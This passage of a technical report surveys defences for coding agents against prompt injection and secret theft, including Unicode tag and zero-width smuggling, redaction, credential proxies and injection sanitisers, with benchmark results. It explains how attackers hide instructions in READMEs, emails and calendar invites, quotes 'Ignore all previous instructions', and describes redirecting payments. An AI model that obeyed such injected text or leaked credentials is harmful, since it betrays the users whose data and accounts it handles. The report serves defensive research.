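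These failures differ from a detector's mistakes because engineers can usually find the fault and correct the rule. Anthropic repaired Cowork with a proxy that rejects any request to Anthropic's API that lacks the session's own token. OpenAI advises users who expect attacks through changing addresses to also enforce the network rules at a lower layer. In both cases, a program can determine from the request or the connection whether to allow it. Whether a sentence in a README is an attack depends on what the user wants and what the README's author meant, and no lower layer of the system has that information.

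A detector is therefore a poor choice as the only protection for a user's credentials. By the taxonomy's standards, though, a sandbox could still include one. The layer for controlling actions includes lists of forbidden commands, which get a strength of only 1 because an agent can achieve the same result with a different command. The scoring guide describes controls at this layer as generally possible to bypass, and recommends using them on top of stronger ones. A detector that attackers can evade by rewording would presumably get the same score and be used in the same way.

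### A sandbox with a prompt scanner

Some vendors, including Anthropic, Google and GitHub, have systems that combine isolation with checks on what the model reads. Symbiotic Code, a coding agent from Symbiotic Security, offers a Docker-based sandbox and a prompt scanner on the same settings page. The scanner checks the user's prompts before the agent processes them, and checks tool results and the agent's output as they appear.

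The scanner looks for five kinds of sensitive data:

- passwords, GitHub tokens and API keys
- access keys for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds
- private keys, encryption keys and the values of environment variables
- personal data, namely email addresses, phone numbers, home addresses and US social security numbers
- payment card numbers

When the scanner finds a match, it can warn the user, redact the data or block the text. An organisation can lock the settings so that individual developers can't change them. None of its categories covers injected instructions. In the README example, the scanner would let the attacker's demand through unless the text included something like an email address. Otherwise, it would act only when the agent read `.env` and the passwords came back as a tool result.

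Combining network rules with a scanner still makes sense against password theft, because each blocks a route the other leaves open. The network rules can block a shell command that uploads `.env` directly, which the scanner would miss. Symbiotic Security notes that these rules don't apply to built-in tools such as the web page fetcher, but a model that has received only a placeholder can't send the real token through them. The attacker's instruction still reaches the model, though, and the attacker could ask for something other than a password, such as a change to the project's code.

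## Removing hidden characters and secrets by fixed rules

Symbiotic's scanner can find a GitHub token without interpreting the text around it, because GitHub's tokens follow a known format. Invisible characters are even easier to find. Unicode, the standard for computer text, gives every character a number, so a program only has to look for certain numbers. The case for sanitising is strongest here because neither check depends on what the author meant, and honest users rarely lose anything they need.

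### Text that a person can't see

A model receives every character in a file, including those a screen doesn't show. Unicode includes a block of invisible "tag" characters, which originally marked the language of a text. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024) describes the block as an invisible copy of ASCII, the old set of English letters, digits and punctuation. An attacker can hide a whole sentence by adding E0000, in hexadecimal notation, to the number of each character, so that the letter R changes from 52 to the invisible E0052. In an example from AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, an email looks harmless to its recipient but contains an invisible instruction to delete the entire inbox.

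Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, describes a second method, which writes each letter as eight binary digits. A zero-width space stands for 0 and a zero-width non-joiner for 1, so the instruction "Reply VIOLET" becomes 96 invisible characters. Attackers can also attach text to an emoji, usually with variation selectors, which are invisible characters that normally control how the character before them looks. FireTail's *Peek a boo emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026) warns that an audit log may then record only a smiley face, so investigators can't tell why the model acted as it did.

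HTML comments use ordinary letters, but browsers don't display anything between `<!--` and `-->`. GitHub also leaves them out when it displays a README, but `cat README.md` prints them.

All these methods work even against a careful user. The developer in the README example could read the file in a browser, find nothing wrong and start the agent. If the hidden text is removed, the model reads the same README as the developer.

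### A cleaning rule and its exceptions

AWS publishes a short function that deletes all tag characters. Graves recommends also removing suspicious zero-width sequences. A fuller rule along these lines could work as follows:

1. Delete any stray surrogates. These are halves of characters, which some programming languages store in two parts.
2. Delete every tag character, except in the flags of England, Scotland and Wales.
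3. Keep a zero-width character only where ordinary writing uses one, such as between two emoji or between letters of a script that needs it, and never keep several in a row.
4. Keep a variation selector only in the combinations that Unicode lists.
5. Start again from the first step, until a pass changes nothing.

The exceptions protect ordinary text. The flag of England is a black flag followed by invisible tags for the letters "gbeng" and an end marker. AWS's function deletes these tags and leaves a plain black flag, which AWS accepts as a minor loss. Zero-width joiners matter more because they combine a man, a woman and a child into one family emoji and control the shapes of letters in several Indian scripts. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner inside everyday words. AWS's function leaves zero-width characters alone, which preserves all these uses but also lets Graves's binary messages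 through.

The repetition in the last step guards against attackers who split one tag character around another. Java, a common programming language, stores each tag character as two halves. An attacker can write two first halves followed by two second halves, so that the middle two form a tag character. When a program deletes that character, the outer two halves meet and form another. AWS therefore deletes stray halves and repeats the process until nothing changes.

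Even a rule this simple can go wrong. The Java version of AWS's function cuts each character's number down to its last 16 bits before it checks for stray halves. This makes more than 2,000 rare Chinese characters look like halves, so the function deletes them. But an engineer can correct the check in one line and test the fix on every character in Unicode.

Removing hidden characters mainly causes problems for programmers who work with them. If a developer asks an agent to find the invisible character that breaks a build, the agent receives a file from which that character has already been removed. Many coding agents also edit a file by quoting the exact text to replace, and the quotation won't match if the original file still contains the hidden characters. The filter can reduce both problems by leaving a visible note, such as "12 hidden characters removed here".

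HTML comments are just as easy to delete, but people use them more. Developers leave notes for each other in them, and projects use them to tell contributors how to fill in a bug report. Deleting them therefore makes more sense for a web page the agent only reads than for a file it has to edit. Deleting comments also doesn't catch white text on a white background, which a program can detect only by working out how the page would look.

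### How often models obey invisible text

Graves tested five models with 30 trivia questions. Each question contained an instruction in invisible characters to give a different answer. In some runs the model could use a Python tool to decode the characters. The system prompt ranged from giving no hint about hidden text to giving complete decoding rules. Graves collected 8,308 answers, including some to questions without hidden text.

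Without the tool or a hint, no model followed the invisible instruction more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hint, the rate ranged from 0% to 11%. The second condition is the closest match to a coding agent reading a stranger's file, because the agent can run code but nobody has told it to look for hidden text.

Rates were much higher in tests that included help with decoding. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the hidden instruction 71.2% of the time when it had the tool, but that figure averages four conditions, three of which included a hint. With the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed instructions hidden in tag characters every time. GPT-5.2 followed instructions hidden in zero-width characters about 70% of the time, but almost never followed those in tag characters, so a defence that covers only one encoding may protect one company's models and not another's.

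An attacker who controls only a README can't add a hint to the system prompt. Graves points out that an attacker who supplies a tool's description may be able to, and such descriptions can come from an agent's MCP servers. An attacker could also put the hint in the visible part of the README, although it would look suspicious there. Graves didn't test this. The experiment provides little evidence about theft, because the hidden instruction only asked for a wrong answer. When Graves added "Ignore all previous instructions", GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4 obeyed less often, but Claude Sonnet 4 did so more often.

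The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Based on these figures, invisible text is a fairly weak attack against an agent that is given no hint. It is still worth removing because the rule is so easy to apply and users can't see the text to review it.

### What the providers do about it

Providers disagree about who should remove hidden characters. In 2024 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, used tag characters to smuggle instructions into Microsoft Copilot and extract data through hidden links. Language Log reports that Microsoft then dealt with the threat.

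Google took the opposite position on its Gemini assistant. vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* describes an attack through calendar invitations. The user opens an event and sees the title "Meeting", but Gemini also reads the hidden characters and may present the attacker's version of the event. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025) records that Google declined to patch this. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that Google considers it social engineering, meaning the attacker deceives a person, and leaves the responsibility with the user. That is a weak argument when the user cannot see the text. A stronger argument for Google is that an attacker can also write the instruction in plain language, which no character rule would remove. That limits the value of a fix, but it isn't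 a reason to leave out one that takes little work.

BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that FireTail found the same weakness in Grok and DeepSeek, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack. A model can resist the attack even if its provider doesn't remove the hidden characters. In Graves's tests, Claude Opus 4 could decode the tag characters, which means Anthropic's API had passed them to the model. Developers who build their own agents therefore can't assume that the provider removes these characters.

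AWS expects its customers to clean the text themselves, and calls these protections fundamental for critical applications. As an alternative to its cleaning function, it offers a guardrail that blocks the whole text, which it tells customers to test for false positives. The guardrail detects unwanted characters using a description and five sample phrases, an indirect way to recognise a fixed range of character codes. The function is the better choice for most agents.

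### How redaction works, and where it fails

Redaction can keep secrets from the model provider and anyone else who can read the conversation, though it doesn't stop an injection. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* cites press reports that a security researcher caught Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, uploading developers' entire Git repositories to cloud storage. A fake API key and database password, planted in a `.env` file as a test, appeared unchanged in the traffic. A program that redacts only tool results would probably have missed this, because a bulk upload doesn't have to pass through the prompt. But redaction can help when an agent runs `cat .env`, which also sends the file's contents to the provider.

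Complete redaction has three steps. A program finds each secret, replaces it with a placeholder, and restores the real value before running any tool the model calls that needs it.

AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* describes a version that starts with a placeholder, so no filter has to search for the secret. The agent writes a reference to a secret in AWS's storage service, and a small program called `asm-exec` fetches the value when the command runs. This relies partly on the agent following written guidance. An agent that ignores it could still request the secret directly, so AWS calls the method a best-effort defence, "not a security boundary".

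The first step fails when a secret has no recognisable format. Many access tokens start with a fixed prefix, but a database password can be any word. A program can instead search for the exact values of secrets it has been given. Dotenvx's *Redact environment variable secrets in Codex* does this with a tool that wraps Codex and replaces those values in what Codex prints. Codex still receives the real values, so this seems to protect the screen and the logs more than the prompt. Exact matching also misses a password that a command has encoded, and it can remove too much. In Dotenvx's example the secret is the word `World`, which could easily appear in harmless output.

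Replacing a secret causes trouble when the task depends on its value. Suppose the build in the README example fails because the developer pasted a password into `.env` with one character missing. The agent sees a placeholder and can't find the mistake. If it rewrites the file and no program restores the original value, it may overwrite the password with the placeholder.

### What Amp and Codex remove

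Amp is a coding agent that uses models from several companies. According to Amp's *Security Reference*, it redacts secrets before they reach the model, the local cache or Amp's own servers. It looks for credentials from large cloud providers, access tokens for services such as GitHub, Slack and Stripe, and keys for model providers, as well as general patterns such as password fields. Amp's *Secret redaction* gives `[REDACTED:aws-access-key-id]` as an example placeholder, from which the model can tell what kind of value is missing. Amp doesn't describe a step that restores the value.

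Amp calls its redaction best-effort and warns that it may miss secrets that are encoded or in unusual formats. If that happens, Amp suggests editing the message that came before the secret and resending it, which overwrites the copy on Amp's servers. Amp also suggests replacing the exposed secret, which matters more because editing the message can't remove the secret from a model provider that has already received it.

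Amp also lists redaction among its defences against prompt injection, though it helps only by reducing what a hijacked agent can reveal.

OpenAI's Codex can remove secrets from the environment variables (named values that programs inherit when they start) that it passes to the commands it runs. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists settings that control which variables Codex passes, including one for a filter that removes variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, writes that the filter is on by default, though OpenAI's reference doesn't state the default. None of the settings in the reference redacts the text of the prompt.

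The filter checks only a variable's name. It would remove `KEYBOARD_LAYOUT` and keep `DB_PASSWORD`, and it has no effect on a password in a `.env` file. It can also remove a value the task needs. Vaughan describes tools that depend on `GITHUB_TOKEN` and fail with an "authentication failed" error, with no sign that Codex removed the token. A developer or the agent may then spend a long time looking for the fault in the wrong place.

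The cloud version of Codex makes the secrets a user has configured available only during setup, when it installs the software the project needs, so it doesn't have to guess from names what is secret. The drawback is that an honest agent can't use those secrets later, for instance to run a test against a live service.

Codex does redact text in one feature. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex can save notes from earlier sessions and removes secrets from them. The feature is off by default, and the redaction applies to the stored notes, not to the prompts of the session where the secret first appeared. OpenAI still advises users to review the files before sharing them.

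### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Redaction has to find a secret in text that is already on its way to the model. A credential proxy doesn't need to search, because the secret never enters the sandbox. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy that runs on the host. The agent sends a request with a dummy value, such as `proxy-managed`, in place of the key. If the destination belongs to a service that the user has set up, the proxy finds the real key, overwrites the request's authentication details with it, and forwards the request. In a test that DZone published, a search of the sandbox's environment variables found no keys or passwords, although the agent made authenticated requests throughout the session.

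Anthropic recommends the same arrangement for deployments that need extra security, and LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy* describes one for its own sandboxes. Vercel points out that overwriting the header also prevents code in the sandbox from substituting its own credential. An attacker who plants their own key in an instruction therefore can't use it to upload the user's files to their account at that service. This would help against attacks like the one on Claude Cowork, where the upload went to an allowed destination.

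The method doesn't work for programs that check a key's format when they start and would reject the dummy value, or for services that expect the key in the body of the request. For these cases Docker has an experimental option that creates a random placeholder and replaces it with the real value wherever it appears in a request to a chosen site. This is riskier because, if the site lets users post comments, an injected instruction could make the agent post the placeholder, and the proxy would replace it with the real token and so publish it. Docker recommends its ordinary method wherever possible. It also warns that if a user logs in to a third-party agent inside the sandbox, the real token may end up in the sandbox.

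A proxy prevents theft of the credential but not misuse. A hijacked agent with access to GitHub through the proxy can still delete a branch. Docker similarly lets programs in the sandbox request signatures from an SSH key without reading it, so a hijacked agent can request them too. A proxy can limit what the credential can be used for. In some sessions Anthropic hosts, for example, a GitHub proxy refuses authenticated requests for any repository an administrator hasn't granted access to.

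| Risk | Redacting the prompt | Adding credentials at a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| The model provider receives a secret | Removed if the program recognises the secret | Removed for credentials that stay outside the sandbox |
| A command uploads a secret without printing it | Remains | Removed for the same credentials, because the command finds only a dummy value |
| A hijacked agent misuses a service it may access | Remains | Remains, within any limits the proxy sets |
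| The agent reads personal data in a file | Reduced if the program looks for personal data | Remains |
| A hostile instruction reaches the model | Remains | Remains |

A proxy is clearly better than redaction for any credential it can handle, because it doesn't depend on recognising the secret and also covers commands whose output never reaches the prompt. But it protects only what the developer has moved out of the sandbox. In the README example, the passwords are in the project folder, so the agent can read them whether or not a proxy is running. Redaction might still keep some of them from the model provider.

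## Whether software can tell an injected instruction from ordinary text

The injected instruction in the README example contains no secret and no hidden characters, so a program can catch it only by judging its purpose. Several programs now do this well on public tests, but those tests contain few of the legitimate instructions that coding agents depend on.

### Scores and thresholds

A detector is usually a small language model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. The operator chooses the threshold, the score at which the detector withholds a text.

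Suppose a detector gives the hostile README a score of 0.7, a maintainers' note to agents 0.8 and an ordinary list of changes 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the program withholds both the README and the note. At 0.75 it withholds only the note, and at 0.9 it lets everything through. No threshold stops the attack and keeps the note, because the detector scores the note higher than the README. Raising the threshold reduces false positives (harmless texts that the detector flags) but lets more attacks through, so reducing both kinds of error requires a detector that ranks texts better.

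Detectors that block injected instructions can also reduce the number of ordinary tasks an agent completes. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, tested a public detector from the company Protect AI with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks in email and office work, banking, travel and Slack, where some of the tool results contain planted instructions. The detector cut the strongest attack's success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, from 26% to 4%. It also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking from 62% to 39%.

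Das and colleagues tested a different detector, Sentinel, and blocked the agent whenever Sentinel raised an alarm. No attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded, but GPT-4o completed only 7% of its tasks when no attack was under way, compared with 69% without the detector. The perfect security score means little, because an agent that can barely work is also hard to hijack.

### Why most alarms can be false

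Even a detector with a low error rate can raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose an organisation's agents receive 100,000 tool results, of which 10 are hostile. A detector that catches 90% of hostile results and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag 9 hostile results and about 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9 | 1 | 10 |
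| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |

Only 9 of about 1,009 alarms are real, or fewer than one in a hundred. In general, if p is the share of results that are hostile, t the share of hostile results the detector catches, and f the share of harmless results it flags, then:

share of alarms that are real = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The false positive rate matters far more than the share of attacks caught. Catching every attack would add only one real alarm to the nine. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless results.

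The user of a coding agent would quickly notice a detector wrongly withholding harmless results. If the detector does this 1% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it withholds at least one harmless result in a turn with 200 tool calls is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

The figure of 10 hostile results is an assumption, and the true share depends on where the text comes from. In a study published in April 2026, Google searched for injections in Common Crawl, an archive of the public web that adds a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages each month but leaves out most social media. A simple search for typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI", found mostly harmless pages, many of them research papers, security articles and teaching material about prompt injection.

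To separate these from real attempts, Google passed the matching pages to its Gemini model, which judged the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fit the page's subject. People then reviewed the results. Most of the remaining injections were pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, instructions for AI systems to stay away, or guidance for AI summaries. One page directed AI readers to a second page that never finishes loading. A few injections aimed to steal data, and others told the assistant to delete all the files on the user's machine, but these were crude and often looked like experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

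Google doesn't report how many malicious pages it found, so the study can't supply the missing number in the calculation. A search for fixed phrases is also cruder than a trained detector. But the study does show which harmless texts cause false alarms. Running two detectors in a row would greatly reduce false alarms if their mistakes were unrelated, but a security article that quotes an attack could easily mislead both. A developer who asks an agent to research prompt injection would get far more false alarms than the average user.

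An operator can raise the share of alarms that are real by scanning only text from riskier sources. If 1,000 of the 100,000 results were hostile, the same detector would raise 900 real alarms and 990 false ones. Strangers' comments on a public project may come closer to that rate than the developer's own files do. The other way to reduce the damage is to make each false alarm less disruptive.

### CommandSans

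CommandSans deletes only the text it identifies as instructions to an AI, so a false alarm in a long email removes a sentence instead of the whole email. Das and colleagues chose this design because real traffic is overwhelmingly harmless, so false positives affect every user while few ever encounter an attack. They also avoid having to judge whether an instruction is malicious, which depends on the user's task.

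The researchers trained the first version on 4,000 texts, none of them attacks. Half came from BFCL, a collection of examples in which models call tools, and half from OpenOrca, a collection of ordinary requests to AI assistants. GPT-4 marked the instructions in the texts. The researchers checked 100 samples from each labelling run by hand and found fewer than 5% mislabelled on average.

The extended version, CommandSans*, was also trained on about 5,000 artificial tool results. GPT-4.1 wrote these from the descriptions of real tools on GitHub and marked the fields that an outsider could fill in. The researchers inserted texts from a collection of direct prompt injections and harmless prompts into those fields, again marking only the instructions to an AI. During training they also added random characters and HTML tags, so that the model would still recognise an instruction when an attacker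 had broken up its words. The model has 279 million parameters, far fewer than the models that run agents. It reads at most 512 tokens at once, so it splits longer texts into overlapping sections.

On AgentDojo, CommandSans* greatly reduced the success of the benchmark's standard attack, which presents the attacker's demand as an important message from the user:

| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
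|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defence | 69% | 47% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o, CommandSans* | 77% | 64% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no defence | 89% | 82% | 5.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, CommandSans* | 85% | 79% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 79% | 65% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CommandSans* | 74% | 59% | 0.8% |

Das and colleagues report no significant loss of useful work. With 97 tasks, each task is worth about one percentage point, so the small losses for Claude and Gemini and GPT-4o's gain when there was no attack could all be due to chance. One bad result is not visible in the averages. On the travel tasks, the first version of CommandSans raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 11% to 22%, and the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 64% to 39%. CommandSans* brought the attack success rate back to 11%, but the agent still completed only 46% of the tasks.

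The researchers also trained a similar model to label only malicious injections, rather than all instructions to an AI. With this model, attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded 21.9% of the time, compared with 5.8% for the first version of CommandSans, which had never seen an attack in training. The two models learned from different texts, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that models can learn to recognise instructions to an AI more easily than malicious text.

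Results on the other four benchmarks varied more. The table gives attack success rates, with Sentinel as the blocking detector:

| Benchmark | What it tests | No defence | Blocking detector | CommandSans | CommandSans* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Office tasks with tools | 34.7% | 0.0% | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| BIPIA | Questions about emails, tables and code, and news summaries | 57.1% | 40.7% | 13.8% | 26.5% |
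| InjecAgent | Direct harm and data theft through tools | 46.4% | 0.9% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Agent Security Bench | Agents in ten fields, such as finance | 70.3% | 25.3% | 1.3% (estimate) | 0.0% (estimate) |
| SEP | Whether a model carries out instructions placed in data | 68.3% | 67.5% | 8.8% | 5.7% |

The detector's results range from perfect to almost useless. It did best on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, where the attacks contain obvious phrases such as "Ignore all previous instructions" or "important message". BIPIA places its instructions more subtly, and SEP's are often plain questions or requests with nothing malicious about them. The detector wasn't built to find such harmless instructions, which partly explains the 67.5% on SEP.

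CommandSans did little to stop attacks on BIPIA's questions about code, a worrying result for coding agents that the benchmark's average doesn't show. The attack success rate on these questions was 35.5% without a defence, 35.0% with CommandSans and 33.0% with CommandSans*. Das and colleagues found that the sanitiser had removed the malicious instructions but left the malicious code next to them. The labelling rule doesn't cover that code because it isn't an instruction to an AI.

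Each text in SEP also has a clean version without the planted instruction, which makes it possible to check what the sanitiser removes by mistake. After sanitising, 82% of the texts matched their clean versions exactly. In the rest, the sanitiser had left some of the planted text in place or deleted legitimate text, although the texts remained very similar overall.

Human attackers did little better than the benchmark attacks. In a contest, experts could place one email in an agent's inbox and see which parts CommandSans deleted. Their attempts succeeded 34% of the time without the defence and 2.8% with it. Nearly all of the successful emails broke up words with hyphens and similar marks, which is why the training of CommandSans* included random characters. One email succeeded by presenting its demand as a compliance rule.

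### Following the text to find the instruction

PISanitizer needs no labelled examples, because it relies on the attention that an instruction receives when an openly available model, such as Llama-3.1-8B, tries to follow it. Geng and colleagues also considered the more obvious method of deleting whatever text most influenced the model's answer to the user's real task. That would remove the attacker's words when an attack succeeds, but in a document with no injected instruction it would remove the text that answers the user's question.

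PISanitizer improves on detectors mainly in long documents, where an injection may be one sentence among thousands of tokens. Geng and colleagues found that leading detectors often couldn't tell whether such a document contained an injection. PISanitizer looks directly for the influential run of words, without first deciding whether there is an injection. The researchers report attack success rates close to zero, even against an attacker who knows the parameters of the model that answers the user.

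PISanitizer reacts to any sentence that a model readily follows, so it might catch the disguised build step in the README, which CommandSans would leave alone. But it could also delete the real build steps on either side.

### Keeping only the data the agent needs

OpenAI advises developers to choose in advance which fields to extract from outside text. Yu and colleagues instead let the model decide at each step. Before a tool runs, the model specifies what data it expects, in what format, and what values would make sense. After the tool returns, the model extracts only the data that fits that description.

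For example, an agent emailing a colleague may look up the colleague's contact record, which includes a comments field that an attacker could have written in. The agent needs only the email address, which has a recognisable format, so the comments never reach the agent.

This doesn't help when the agent needs free text, for instance to summarise an email, so Yu and colleagues added a second check, CheckTool. It shows the text to a model and observes whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the model gets the text again with the tool's name and has to remove the words that prompted the call.

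With both steps together, the strongest attack on AgentDojo almost never worked, but the agents completed far fewer tasks when nobody was attacking them:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, both steps | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 48% | 26.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 29% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 84% | 45% | 29.8% | 0.1% |

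Qwen3, the strongest of the three models when no defence was used, completed 64% of tasks with extraction alone, so CheckTool probably caused much of the remaining loss. Yu and colleagues found that models that reason more are more likely to mistake ordinary data for a trigger and delete it. They expect extraction to improve as models do, but say CheckTool needs more work.

Unlike a detector, this defence doesn't have to recognise an attack, because it discards anything the agent didn't request. But the extraction is done by an ordinary language model that reads hostile text. Das and colleagues chose a model that can only label tokens to avoid this weakness. A README would be difficult for both steps. The agent needs the build instructions, which are written to make the reader run commands, so even a harmless README would probably trigger CheckTool.

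Yu and colleagues also describe an attack that their method misses. The user asks the agent to send a payment to Doctor John, and an injected sentence gives the attacker's address as Doctor John's. The agent asks for an address, receives one in the right format, and then calls the tool the user wanted, but with the wrong recipient.

### Checking the text and the destination together

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) can block this kind of attack because it also checks where an action is going. Many tools return records with separate fields, such as an email's sender and body. An outsider can write any address into the body, but the email tool fills in the sender field.

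SPILLWAY keeps a list of the people, accounts and addresses that tools have returned in fields of this kind. When the agent tries to send something or make a payment, the program allows any recipient that the user named. A recipient that appeared only in tool results must be on the list and must not also appear in free text. An address for Doctor John that appears only in the body of a message fails this test.

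The rule would also block legitimate requests, such as a request to send a report to an address in the meeting notes. Fixed exceptions cover cases like this, and a local model can review and reverse other refusals.

A separate sanitiser cleans tool results by fixed rules before the agent reads them. It removes forged conversation markers, passages that address the agent about its task or dictate a tool call, and claims that a payee's account has changed. It keeps a record of what it removed, and the reviewing model may never approve a recipient listed in it. Without the sanitiser, the reviewing model approved a transfer to the attacker's account when a user had asked the agent to pay a bill.

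Lim and colleagues tried AgentDojo's standard attack 2,847 times on agents with SPILLWAY, using three models, and it never redirected an action to the attacker. Without a defence, the attack succeeded about 30% of the time on average. With SPILLWAY, task completion fell from 54% to 52% when there was no attack and rose from 42% to 47% under attack. The fall was much smaller than with tool result parsing, although the two tests used different models.

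The researchers also tested the system with parts of it switched off. With the smallest model, the destination check stopped every attack without the sanitiser. Adding the sanitiser raised the share of tasks completed under attack by about 10 percentage points in both Slack and travel. An agent that never reads the attacker's demand doesn't waste effort on calls that the program will refuse. In this design, then, the destination check provides most of the security, and sanitising mainly keeps the agent on the user's task.

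The results deserve some caution because one of the sanitiser's rules looks for the markers that AgentDojo's standard attack puts around its demand, which real attackers have no reason to use. SPILLWAY let through 1.4% of a separate set of 144 banking attacks, which a program had refined against another defence. It doesn't prevent harm that needs no new recipient, such as false information in a message to the right person.

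SPILLWAY needs tools that return separate fields and someone to declare which tool arguments name a recipient. A shell returns plain text and accepts any command. In the README example, the file would come back as one block of text and the upload would be part of a command line, so SPILLWAY as described would have little to compare. A sandbox's network rules can check the upload's destination without relying on fields.

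### Honest instructions in data

CommandSans and PISanitizer rest on the premise that data doesn't need to contain instructions, and AgentDojo is a weak test of that premise. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing benchmarks rarely include helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence can do well by ignoring every instruction it finds. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads.

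Their own benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. In each task the agent has to read at least one helpful instruction to finish, such as a message on a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. The attacker's text appears only where an outsider could plausibly put it, for instance in an advertising banner. Li and colleagues tested three blocking detectors with GPT-4o:

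| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Protect AI's detector | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, from Meta | 60% | 21% | 27% |

The first two detectors made the agent nearly useless. Prompt Guard 2 let legitimate instructions through but missed most attacks. When it caught one, the program discarded the whole tool result, including the facts the agent needed, so the agent completed few tasks under attack. Results were similar with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

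AgentDyn probably overstates how often false alarms ruin ordinary tasks, because every task in it contains a helpful instruction and a single false alarm can ruin the task. Its tasks are also longer than AgentDojo's and use realistic web pages, which may cause detector errors for other reasons. But if an agent completes none of 60 ordinary tasks with a detector running, the detector isn't ready to block text on its own.

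AgentDyn didn't include CommandSans. CommandSans's labelling rules would probably leave "Please log in first" in AgentDyn's checkout example alone, because it addresses a customer, but would probably flag the maintainers' note in a file written for coding agents. Website owners also write honest instructions to AI systems. Google found pages with instructions for AI systems to add relevant context when summarising them. It classed these as harmless, but noted that a similar instruction could just as easily add misinformation.

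The methods differ in what they would do with the maintainers' note if the agent came across it in a tool result:

| Method | Likely effect on the note | Test with honest instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking detector | Withholds the whole file if the score is too high | AgentDyn, with the results above |
| CommandSans | Deletes the note | None with project files |
| PISanitizer | Deletes the note if a model readily follows it | Assumes that data contains no instructions |
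| Tool result parsing | Drops the note unless the agent was looking for it, and CheckTool may delete it | None with project files |
| SPILLWAY | Deletes the note if its wording matches a rule | AgentDyn, but not project files |

SPILLWAY has the best evidence of the four newer methods. On AgentDyn's GitHub tasks, with the small model GPT-4o mini, it completed 58.5% of tasks under attack, and no attack redirected an action. ROPE, a rival defence that checks where each value in a tool call came from, completed 50%. But Lim and colleagues didn't run these tasks without an attack, so the figures don't show how much legitimate work the sanitiser prevented. GitHub tasks with ready-made tools also don't resemble a build repair in which the agent reads whatever files it finds.

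The maintainers' note reaches the model intact if the harness loads it as an instruction file and sanitises only tool results. But in a repository the developer has just downloaded, the attacker may have written that file, which would then also reach the model unsanitised.

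## Attacks that a filter misses

Most of the tests described so far used fixed attacks, many of them written before the defence existed. A real attacker can reword an attack until it gets past the filter, or make a request that looks ordinary even under close inspection. An agent can also cause harm when the prompt contains no hostile text.

### Rewording the attack

In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (October 2025), Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues tested the same filter against fixed attacks and against an attacker that adapted to it. They put two filters, which they call firewalls, between the agent and its tools. The Sanitizer is a language model that receives each tool result together with the user's task and rewrites the result to remove anything that looks like an injection. Before a tool runs, the Minimizer removes any data from the tool call that the user's task doesn't require, so a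 hijacked agent can leak less data.

On AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks, GPT-4o produced these results:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 50% | 57.7% |
| Minimizer | 70% | 50% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74% | 69% | 0% |
| Both | 58% | 59% | 0% |

The Sanitizer stopped every attack. Adding the Minimizer only lowered the task completion rate by another 16 percentage points, because it removed data that the tools needed. The undefended agent was much easier to hijack in this study than in the tests by Das and colleagues, who measured a 34.7% attack success rate with the same model and benchmark, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

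Bhagwatkar and colleagues slightly exaggerate when they say this approach achieves perfect security on four benchmarks. The attack success rate fell to zero on AgentDojo and on τ-bench, which tests agents in conversations with users, but 0.3% of the basic attacks on InjecAgent still worked. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 69% to 16%. The researchers attribute the remaining successes to the benchmark, which counts any use of an attacker's tool as a successful attack, even if the tool does something harmless. They also report that the Sanitizer had no false positives, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that two legitimate tasks failed because it had deleted something the agent needed.

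The researchers treat their own high scores as evidence that the benchmarks are too easy. They also found faults in how three of them work:

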